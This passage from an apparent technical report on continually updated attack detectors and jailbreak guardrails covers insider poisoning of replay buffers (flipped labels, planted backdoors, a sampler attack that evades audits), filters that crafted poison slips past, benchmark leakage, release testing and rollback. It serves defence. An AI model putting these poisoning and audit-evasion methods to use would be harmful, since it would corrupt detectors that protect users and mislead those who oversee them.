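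Such filters are also poor at catching carefully designed poison. Liu and Ditzler tried four of them on images of handwritten zeros and ones. The table shows the share of poisoned images each filter found when run on the raw images with a budget of 5%, which is apparently the share of the data it could discard.

| Filter | Wrong labels | PACOL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | 98.5% | 7.8% |
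| Isolation forest | 76.7% | 6.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | 67.1% | 17.9% |
| Local outlier factor | 19.2% | 7.5% |

If that reading of the budget is right, discarding images at random would have found 5% of the poison, so three of the four filters were hardly better than chance against PACOL. The 2025 review of malware poisoning describes another attack, which was designed to stay within the limits of the sphere defence, a filter of the same general kind. The attack succeeded 91% of the time, although it needed 15% of the training data.

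A filter can therefore discard a new attack from an ordinary user and admit samples from someone who knows about the filter. However, simple filters can work very well on mislabelled data, as the first column shows, so a developer with unreliable labels might still accept losing some new attacks.

Holding unusual cases for review would be better than deleting them. The developer could release a case once an analyst has confirmed its label, or once several unrelated accounts have sent something similar. A jailbreak that spreads on a forum would pass the second test quickly. An attack that only one person uses might never pass it and could be among the most dangerous, so an analyst would still have to review some isolated cases.

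## Corruption of stored examples and of replay selection

An attacker with inside access, such as an employee or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account, doesn't need to get past the admission rule. They can change stored inputs, or rewrite stored labels no matter how carefully those were assigned at admission. They can also take over the sampler, the component that picks stored cases for each training batch.

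### How long a corruption lasts

The buffer persists between updates, so a single change to a stored case affects every update until that case leaves the buffer. Suppose an intruder gets into the running example's full buffer once, at the end of week 50, and mislabels all 1,000 cases. New cases then replace the mislabeled ones at different speeds under the two main eviction rules.

| Update after the intrusion | Wrong labels left, oldest out | Wrong labels left, reservoir (average) |
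|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second | 900 | 980 |
| Sixth | 500 | 909 |
| Eleventh | 0 | 833 |
| Fifty-first | 0 | 500 |

When the buffer discards its oldest examples first, 55,000 of the 100,000 replays in the first ten updates use a wrong label. The fast turnover that removes old attacks from this buffer also removes corrupted examples.

Evicting a case doesn't necessarily undo what the detector learned from it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known backdoors in an image classifier that kept no stored examples. All three stopped working after the classifier had learned two or three more tasks. A buffer could keep such a backdoor working. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that replaying poisoned examples may strengthen the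 link between trigger and label.

Guo and colleagues also designed backdoors to survive later training. They interfered with training on one task and trained normally on all later ones. In most tests, the backdoor still worked on more than 90% of triggered images, and the lowest rate was 82%. This attacker could alter the training calculation itself, so the effect of poisoned cases in a buffer might not last as long. Still, a developer can't rely on later clean training to remove a backdoor.

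### Flipped labels in an intrusion detector's buffer

Ariffin and colleagues attacked the buffer of their own network-intrusion detector. Their attacker can write to the stored examples, for instance by breaking into the storage system or the labelling pipeline, but has no access to the model. The first attack gives every stored example a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes in the buffer. The second plants a backdoor. The table shows the results on all eight classes after the last update.

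| Share of each class stored | Accuracy, flipped labels | Macro-F1, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Macro-F1, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean buffer, for comparison | 99.95% | 0.996 | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.53% | 0.207 | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.52% | 0.224 | 99.82% | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.52% | 0.208 | 97.76% | 0.893 |

Flipping every label in a buffer that stored 1% of the training data reduced accuracy to 0.53%. Because the error rate within the buffer was 100%, the result doesn't show that a 1% error rate would ruin accuracy.

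The test was extreme. At the last update, a 1% buffer held about 6,800 examples of the six earlier classes, while the two new classes supplied only 3,545. About two thirds of the training data, including every example of the earlier classes, therefore had wrong labels.

Lower rates of mislabeling seem to do much less damage. When Kim and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with their filter for wrong labels, final accuracy was 21.5% with 20% of the labels wrong, 21.1% with 40% and 18.1% with 60%. At the 20% rate, the filter removed 96% of the wrong labels. These errors were random, but an attacker could choose which labels to flip.

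The poisoned detector in Ariffin and colleagues' experiment appears to have learned each new group of classes and forgotten the earlier ones. They conclude instead that it put almost everything in one class and could no longer learn even the current attacks. But average forgetting was 99.9 percentage points, and forgetting can't exceed the best earlier accuracy, so the detector must have classified each group almost perfectly just after learning it. The final accuracy of about 0.5% also matches the share of the test set that belongs to the two newest classes. Macro-F1 was 0.21, but it would have been about 0.001 if the detector had put everything in one class.

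The detector seems to have learned each new group correctly and forgotten it once the flipped copies entered training. A developer who tested only the newest attacks might therefore see nothing wrong, although Ariffin and colleagues say that label flipping is easy to notice because overall accuracy collapses.

The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of a single intrusion, because the attacker flipped the labels again after every update. It used the version of the data in which benign traffic appears only in the first update. New, correctly labelled benign traffic in every update would counteract some of the flipped labels.

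### A backdoor in the same buffer

To plant the backdoor, the attacker labels some stored examples benign and adds a trigger to them, here a fixed pattern in their packet timing. An attacker can reproduce such a pattern in real traffic by controlling when packets are sent.

Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in six of the nine measurements the detector let through 95–100% of the attack flows that carried the trigger. The other three measurements were 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible for a share of flows.

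Ariffin and colleagues attribute the impossible values to how they estimated success. They subtracted the clean detector's misses from the poisoned detector's and divided by the number of newly triggered flows. One measurement had only 20 triggered flows, so ordinary differences between the two detectors could exceed that number. When the attack targeted the same class twice, triggered flows from the first round also remained in the test data. The other six values are estimates from the same calculation, but they include all three measurements with the 10% buffer.

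The leftover flows may also explain why accuracy fell to 97.76% with the largest buffer. The reported rates imply that the test added the trigger to 10% of each targeted class. This amounts to about 4,900 flows, or 2.2% of the test set, which almost exactly matches the drop in accuracy. The backdoor may therefore have done less harm on ordinary traffic than the table suggests, which would make it harder to notice. Macro-F1 fell further, but the two Heartbleed flows in the test set could account for much of that drop.

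Both attacks used one dataset and one random seed. The effects could be much larger or smaller for a guardrail or a malware detector, or for an attacker who can change only part of the buffer.

### When only the selection is corrupted

An insider can also do damage without changing anything in the buffer. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only the sampler. This attacker can read stored labels and logged losses, but can't change the images, the labels or the model.

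An auditor sees how many stored examples the system replays and what share belongs to each class. The auditor compares these shares with those of the whole buffer, for single batches and over ten batches. The attacker keeps the number of replayed examples fixed and tries to keep the class shares within the permitted deviation.

The tests used four image collections, a buffer of 500 images and four replay methods. The table shows final accuracy for two of the methods, averaged over five runs, under the less detectable of two versions of the attack. ER-ACE is a replay method that reduces how much learning new classes disturbs what the model has learned about old ones.

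| Images | Basic replay | Basic replay, attacked | ER-ACE | ER-ACE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 65.2% | 34.2% |
| CORe50 | 55.4% | 32.5% | 68.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 44.2% | 23.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 23.5% | 13.1% |

The attack cut accuracy by roughly half in most of these tests. On CIFAR-10, average forgetting rose from 55.1 to 82.7 points with basic replay and from 15.2 to 56.9 with ER-ACE. Two other networks had similar losses on CIFAR-100. Training on CIFAR-10 took only about 3.5% longer under attack, so the extra time would hardly reveal the attack.

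Sharshar and colleagues also applied a much stricter standard than the audit, requiring 95% of batches to deviate by no more than 5% of the permitted amount. The less detectable version of the attack met this standard in 12 of 16 combinations of images and replay method, and the more aggressive version met it in eight. Keeping the auditor's exact reference proportions secret might not help much, because when the attacker's copy was 500 training steps out of date, deviations increased but mostly remained far below the audit's limit.

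The size of the loss is hard to explain. With ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, 95% of batches used at most 1% of the permitted deviation, so the class shares barely changed. Most of the harm would have to come from which images the sampler chose within each class. But when Sharshar and colleagues kept the preference for certain images and removed the step that adjusts the class shares, accuracy rose to 68.6%. Other researchers should replicate the attack before anyone relies on the exact figures.

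The audit's weakness doesn't depend on those figures. In the running example, the buffer is half attacks and half benign inputs, and each batch replays 50 stored cases. A sampler that always picked the same 25 attacks and 25 benign inputs would have perfect class shares and the correct replay rate. But it would replay each of those 50 cases 200 times per update and never replay the other 950. With only two labels, class shares provide even less information than they do with 100 image classes.

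*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes how an attacker can disrupt training by changing only the order of the data. An auditor therefore needs to know which examples the system used at each step, as well as the total counts.

### What would reveal each corruption

No single check covers labels, inputs and selection, and most of the checks have little testing behind them.

| Check | What it could reveal | Evidence so far |
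|---|---|---|
| Signed records of stored cases | Labels or inputs changed after signing | A proposal for detectors' buffers |
| Relabelling a random sample | Many flipped labels | A proposal for detectors' buffers |
| Separate control of labels and sampling | Labels that differ from the labelling team's copy | A proposal |
| Class shares and replay rate | Crude bias in selection | Tests on images, in which Amnesia mostly escaped notice |
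| Reproducible random draws | Any departure from the agreed selection | Tests in data audits and model training, but not on replay buffers |
| Tests on older attacks | Forgetting, whatever its cause | Both studies measured forgetting on earlier tasks |

To create a signed record, the labelling system calculates a fingerprint of each case when an analyst confirms it. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the input or the label. The system signs it with a key that the buffer's administrators don't hold. Before each update, the training program recalculates the fingerprints and checks the signatures. The labelling system should also sign the complete list of cases, because signatures on individual cases don't reveal that one is missing.

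A signature can't show that a label was correct when it was signed. If the attacker controls the labelling pipeline, the system will sign false labels. Ariffin and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the buffer and periodically rechecking its labels, as well as protecting it from changes, but they tested none of these measures.

Random rechecks are good at finding widespread corruption and poor at finding a few bad cases. If $k$ of $n$ stored labels are wrong and an analyst rechecks $m$ cases at random, the chance of including at least one wrong label is

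$$1 - \binom{n-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

For a buffer of 1,000 cases and 100 rechecks, the chance is 10% with one wrong label, 65% with ten and 99.5% with 50.

Searching for backdoors also requires looking at the inputs. Lin and colleagues divide each class of new training images into two clusters and treat the more compact one as suspicious, because a shared trigger can make images resemble each other. They designed this method for incoming data, not for a replay buffer. In a review window, it might also flag examples from a real attack campaign because they are similar.

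Separate control means that nobody who can change labels can also choose what the system replays. The sampler could use only case numbers, with no access to labels or losses. According to Sharshar and colleagues, their attack has no effect if the attacker can't tell which classes would do more harm. A sampler without that information could still favour recent cases or leave out old ones, so its choices would need checking too.

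Random draws that others can reproduce would provide such a check. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, developed a procedure for auditing private datasets:

1. The data holder calculates a fingerprint of every item and registers the list with several independent servers.
2. A few seconds later, a public service run jointly by many parties issues a random value.
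3. A fixed formula combines the value with the registered list to select the sample.
4. Anyone with the servers' signed receipts and the revealed items can repeat the calculation.

The data holder can't predict the random value when registering the list, or change the sample afterwards. This holds as long as at least one required server is honest and too few of the parties generating the value collude to control it. For 100,000 items, preparing the list took 0.2 seconds and checking a receipt took less than 0.25 seconds, so both should be quick for a buffer of 1,000 cases. A replay system could select every batch with the same kind of formula, adding the step number.

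An insider might register several versions of the list and show only the most favourable draw. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, a single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten. With five attempts, the chance that at least one draw misses them all rises to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues counter this by having each server accept only one list under a name agreed in advance. They also stress that a fair draw doesn't show that the list was complete or contained the right data.

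Similar methods exist for training. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a public seed and the step number fully determine which examples the sampler draws. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the developer commits to a random seed before training, and the paper's checks caught a wide variety of attacks in experiments.

A correct list of draws still doesn't prove that the training program used them. Other people can exactly reproduce every training step of the language model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), including the order of the data, on ordinary hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) keeps sealed records of fine-tuning and re-runs only selected steps.

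Replay draws are easiest to reproduce when the sampler chooses stored examples uniformly. If it instead picks the examples that an update would harm most, its choice depends on the detector's current parameters, so an auditor has to re-run the detector to check it. This is a reason to prefer uniform replay for intrusion detectors with a class-balanced buffer, where targeting those examples brought no benefit.

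Testing the detector on older attacks can reveal damage even when the developer doesn't know its cause. The test examples must be out of reach of anyone who can change the buffer, or an insider could corrupt both. These tests would have exposed the flipped labels and the biased selection, because both caused severe forgetting. The tests would miss a backdoor unless some of the test attacks carried its trigger, which the developer usually doesn't know.

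## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

An updated detector will almost always score well on its review window. In the running example, it has just trained on each stored case about ten times, so it could score well simply by memorising them.

Testing an update on new hard cases makes almost any change look like an improvement, because these are the cases the old detector got wrong or nearly wrong. If it misclassified 80 of this week's 100, its accuracy on them is 20%, while a replacement that guessed at random would score about 50%.

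The window also contains no attacks older than ten weeks and hardly any ordinary benign traffic. If some of the window's labels are wrong, a detector that learned those errors will score higher on it than one that didn't.

### Five test sets

A release decision needs at least five sets of examples, with a separate result for each.

| Test set | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks held out from training | Whether the detector learned the attack or only the stored examples | Other examples of the same attacks, preferably from other senders |
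| Each older attack family | Forgetting | An archive that outlasts the window |
| Ordinary benign traffic | The false positive rate | A random sample of recent traffic |
| Hard benign inputs | False alarms on harmless inputs that resemble attacks | Past false alarms, and inputs that people write for the purpose |
| Later data | How well the update copes with further change | Traffic that arrives after training ends |

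Public collections can supply some of the test data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, approximates deployed traffic with ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection, for hard benign inputs.

The false-positive rates for the two benign sets should be reported separately, because a detector could flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic but 30% of the look-alikes. The rate for ordinary traffic determines how many false alarms there will be, and the rate for look-alikes shows which users will get most of them.

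The developer has to save test examples of an attack family while it is still active, because there may be no new examples to collect once the family has left the window.

### Leakage between training and testing

A test set overstates accuracy if it contains near-copies of the training examples. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) removed exact copies by comparing a short code calculated from each text. But changing a single character changes the code, so this check misses a jailbreak that differs from a stored one only in a name. The study also ran a stricter test, training on four collections of jailbreaks and testing on five others.

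A large test set may also contain little variety. *Beyond AUROC* found that one published set of jailbreaks repeats the same harmful request and varies mainly the string of characters at the end. The paper therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the string.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the split can matter. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts. The ROC-AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same collections, but 0.912 when he held out each collection in turn. Many collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising the collection. A separate classifier identified the collection with 96.6% accuracy. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which remained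 on collections that contained both kinds of prompt.

Holding out a whole type of jailbreak can still leave similar types in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that detection of some held-out types was near-perfect for this reason. Detection dropped most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others.

A developer needs to group related examples before splitting them into training and test sets. Holding out new requests that use a known jailbreak template tests whether the update worked. To test whether the detector can recognise something new, the developer has to hold out the whole template, which will usually produce a lower score. Both results are useful, but the first is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on future attacks.

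Using one test set repeatedly causes leakage too. If an update fails and the developer adjusts the training until it passes, the developer has indirectly fitted the detector to the test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive over-fitting. Adding a missed test attack to the buffer is a more direct leak. That attack and its close variants should then be removed from the test set.

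Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how much reuse costs. Their general formula for the number of labelled examples is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the measured accuracy and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point and a chance of 0.01%, a single test needs about 46,000 examples. Testing 32 models on the same set needs 63,000 if the developer never sees the results. If the developer learns after each test whether the model passed, there are $2^{32}$ possible histories of passes and failures, and each could lead to a different next model. Covering them all raises the number to about 157,000.

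The formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) requires about two million examples in total if every model gets a fresh test set. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and a developer who isn't trying to beat the test will probably need far fewer. Renggli and colleagues suggest sending the results to someone outside the development team, or replacing the test set after a fixed number of uses. The team can then use the old set for development.

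### How many benign inputs a test needs

Suppose the old detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign inputs, and the developer wants to block any update that raises the rate to 0.2%. In the running example, that increase means about 100 more false alarms a week. A test on 1,000 benign inputs would be almost useless, because the expected number of false alarms is one at the old rate and two at the higher rate.

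If errors are rare and independent, the number of false alarms $X$ among $n$ inputs roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is $n$ times the false positive rate. The developer needs a limit $c$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$P(X \ge c \mid 0.001n) \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X < c \mid 0.002n) \le \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of stopping an update whose false-alarm rate is still 0.1%, and $\beta$ is the chance of releasing one whose rate has doubled. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, the test needs about 9,100 benign inputs and stops the release at 15 false alarms. With both at 5%, it needs about 15,700 inputs and stops the release at 23. The general formula of Renggli and colleagues would require about six million inputs, because it doesn't account for the errors being rare.

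To count the false alarms in a random sample of 15,700 inputs, an analyst needs to label only the inputs that the detector flags. In the running example's traffic, the detector would flag between 30 and 50 of them, including about 15 real attacks, and an analyst could check these in a morning. Measuring the miss rate on live traffic is much harder because the missed attacks are among the thousands of inputs that the detector did not flag.

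The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the detector wrongly flags 200 similar prompts from one customer, that is closer to one mistake than to 200, and the sample should cover more customers and more days.

### Sangfor's release rule

Ming and colleagues describe a release rule with explicit thresholds. After each round of training, the system measures the F1 score on the new threat and the largest fall in F1 on any earlier threat, compared with the version in production.

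| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Generate new training data and try again |
| F1 is at least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Run a corrective training stage, then repeat the test |

The corrective stage is the reinforcement learning described earlier for the role-play round. It penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. The classical-Chinese round also needed this stage, which raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7, enough for release. The stage adds about eight hours to a round that normally takes 16.

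People confirm each threat before a round starts, and take over if the system fails twice. Over two months between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats, meaning that the guardrail passed Sangfor's own test on them. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text, in which the models that generate the training data were weak. The study doesn't report how many attacks like the 14 closed ones got through afterwards.

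The rule compares each version only with the one before, so it can miss a gradual decline. The score on a threat could fall by 4.9 points in every round without blocking a release, and after five rounds it would be almost 25 points lower. This didn't happen in the study, where the score on classical Chinese went from 96.7 to 96.2 over five further rounds. Comparing each version with the best earlier score, as the forgetting measure $F_k(t)$ does, would catch a gradual decline without extra testing.

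F1 is also a poor guide to false alarms in live traffic, because it depends on how common attacks are. The guardrail scored an F1 of 98.6 on gambling, with 98.9% of attacks caught and a false positive rate of 1.5%, on a test set that was nearly half harmful. At the same rates, the running example would have 99 caught attacks and about 1,500 false alarms a week, for an F1 of about 12. The real result should be better, since the benign test cases were unusually hard, but the rule sets no limit on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues mention a release review that may cover this, but they don't describe it.

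Some of the test sets are also small. The one for false safety advice has 56 benign inputs, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 5%. The six new-threat sets together have 4,288 benign inputs, fewer than half of the 9,100 in the calculation above.

### Keeping everything or keeping a buffer

Instead of using a bounded buffer, Sangfor retrains on everything it has kept. The training set started with about 200,000 records, and each round adds roughly 2,400. At seven new threats a month, the training set would double in about a year, and training would probably take 12 hours instead of six.

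A bounded buffer would shorten Sangfor's update round only from 16 hours to about ten. Training on 2,400 new records and 10,000 stored ones would process about 6% as much data as full retraining and might take 20 minutes instead of six hours, but confirming the threat, generating the data and checking it would still take ten hours. For a small guardrail whose developers can keep old data, full retraining seems well worth the extra computation.

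The balance changes when new data arrive in bulk. In the deepfake benchmark that Pellegrini and colleagues used, each update brings $N = 32{,}000$ new images. With $M$ stored images, the cost of update $k$ relative to full retraining is

$$\frac{N + M}{(k+1)\,N}$$

For a buffer of 10,000 images, this is 66% at the first update, 15% at the eighth, and would be 5% at the 24th, which would represent 20 years of new image generators. A malware company with hundreds of thousands of new files a day has even more to gain from a buffer, if its tests on older families show an acceptable loss.

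### Malware once caught and now missed

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measures security regression, the new misses that an average can hide, with the negative flip rate. This is the share of test examples that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

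The positive flip rate (PFR) measures the opposite change. If the previous version was the best so far, forgetting equals NFR − PFR.

To reduce negative flips, the study adds a penalty from image classification called positive congruent training. For each training example, the penalty is

$$\left(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x) = y]\right)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

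Inside the formula's squared distance, $f$ stands for the detector's raw outputs. The method resembles dark experience replay, but it pulls the new detector harder towards the old outputs on examples that the old detector classified correctly. The study sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which gives those examples a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1.

The main tests used two collections of Android apps, ELSA (2017–2019) and TESSERACT (2014–2018), with an update for every three months of data. The replay buffer held 200 general examples, so it wasn't a review window. The table shows average results on past and current malware over five runs.

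| Training | ELSA, malware caught | ELSA, negative flips | TESSERACT, malware caught | TESSERACT, negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| Replay | 83.2% | 2.76% | 85.7% | 2.28% |
| Penalty | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| Replay and penalty | 81.9% | 1.00% | 81.4% | 1.33% |
| All data so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

Ordinary replay left most of the negative flips in place. Adding the penalty to replay cut them by nearly two thirds on ELSA and by about two fifths on TESSERACT, but the detector also caught less malware. For every 100 malware samples on TESSERACT, it avoided about one negative flip at each update but missed about four more samples overall. That looks like a bad trade unless customers care much more about negative flips than about other misses.

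The penalty reduced malware detection even more in a larger neural network that reads an app's instructions in sequence. It cut flips from 7.1% to 3.4%, but the share of malware caught fell from 76% to 64%. Precision rose in both cases, so part of the effect may be that the penalty made the detectors flag fewer apps overall. Comparing detectors with and without the penalty at the same false positive rate would show how large that part is, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

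Training on all data so far, with each update continuing from the previous detector, kept flips low without reducing detection. Sangfor restarts from the base model every round, which could produce more flips, since models from separate training runs often disagree on individual inputs even when their average performance matches. Ming and colleagues report no flip rates.

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is as poorly suited to a review window as dark experience replay, for the same reason. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would restrict the penalty to examples the old detector classified correctly. In the study's search, detection scores fell as $\alpha$ rose, which also favours a low value.

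Counting flips is useful even without the penalty. A developer can run the old and new detectors on the older attack families and examine each attack that only the old one caught. Ten unrelated misses may be acceptable, but ten misses on variants of the same attack are a reason to stop the release.

### The anchor set

The anchor set, the fixed examples that go into every update, should cover well-known attacks and varied benign inputs that are too easy to enter the buffer. Its size also matters because the examples never leave. If every batch in the running example included 50 anchor examples, training would use anchor examples 10,000 times a week. With 1,000 examples in the set, each would be used 520 times a year, compared with 100 times for a hard case over its whole stay in the buffer. With 50,000 examples, each would be used about ten times a year. The anchor set can be much larger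 than the buffer without adding computation to an update, because the number of anchor examples in each batch stays the same.

Developers can't use the anchor set to measure false alarms, since the detector has trained on it. They need a separate sample, ideally of recent traffic.

A fixed set also goes out of date when customers start to use new software or a content rule changes, so people should revise it on a schedule, check the replacements and number each new version. If the set updated automatically from live traffic, an attacker could influence its contents.

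Sangfor's 200,000 original records work much like an anchor set. Over six rounds, the guardrail's scores on six public safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points. But each round also kept the data from all earlier rounds, so the stability could have come from either the original records or the accumulated data.

### Running the old and new detectors side by side

Before a release, the developer can run the old and new detectors on the same live traffic and act only on the old one's verdicts. This supplies the later data in the list of test sets. Analysts need to label only the inputs on which the detectors disagree, because the others don't affect the comparison. If the detectors disagree on 200 inputs in a week, labelling those 200 shows every attack that week that the new detector newly catches or misses, and every false alarm it adds or removes. It doesn't show the attacks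 that both versions missed.

Renggli and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets a new model change at most 10% of the old one's predictions. That limit is far too loose for an attack detector. In the running example, it would permit 10,000 changed verdicts a week, although only 100 of that week's inputs are attacks.

A week of traffic is enough to measure false alarms but contains too few attacks to measure missed ones reliably. If the new version misses three more attacks out of 100 than the old one, the difference could easily be chance. Attackers also respond to the verdicts they see, so a detector running silently hasn't yet faced anyone trying to get past it. Letting the new version handle a small share of traffic first would expose it to such attackers while limiting the damage from its mistakes.

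### Rolling back a bad update

Rollback means restoring the last detector that worked. The developer needs to have saved both its parameters and its threshold, because using one version's threshold with another version's scores can cause new errors. For a guardrail the size of Sangfor's, a saved copy takes about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Restoring an earlier version of the detector leaves any bad data in the buffer. Suppose 100 wrongly labelled cases enter the running example's buffer in week 51, and that week's update produces a detector that blocks a large customer. The developer restores the version from week 50, and the customer's prompts get through again. At the end of week 52, the update starts from the restored parameters but uses each of the 100 cases another ten times, which is 1,000 of its 10,000 replays. The fault will probably return, and under oldest out the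 cases stay for eight more updates after that.

The faulty detector may also have added bad data while in use. It determined which inputs counted as hard, and under self-labelling it also supplied their labels. Cases from that period need checking even if they are unrelated to the original error.

A safer rollback goes as follows:

1. Stop all scheduled updates and all admissions to the buffer.
2. Restore the last good detector with its threshold.
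3. Restore the copy of the buffer from before the fault, and put every later case in quarantine.
4. Check the labels and sources of the quarantined cases, and return the ones that pass.
5. Train a new update from the restored detector and run all the release tests, with the failure that caused the rollback as an extra test.

Deleting the quarantined cases would be quicker, but they include the newest attacks, which are the reason for the review window. Restoring the saved buffer also brings back the 100 good cases that the bad ones pushed out. If the error entered slowly over many weeks, the latest saved copy will contain it too, so the developer should keep several older copies.

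Retraining from the base model, as Sangfor does, doesn't avoid this problem unless the developer also removes the bad round's records.

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, shows why stopping the updates matters. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file used by the company's bot detector, which doubled the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then exceeded a limit of 200 features and crashed the software that handles traffic, the trade publication Converge Digest reported. No attack or bad label was involved. At 14:24 UTC, engineers stopped new versions of the file from spreading and sent out the last good one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Restoring the good file would have helped little if faulty ones had kept arriving. Cloudflare later changed its systems to fall back on the last good configuration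 where possible. A detector with a review window needs the same protection for its buffer as for its parameters.
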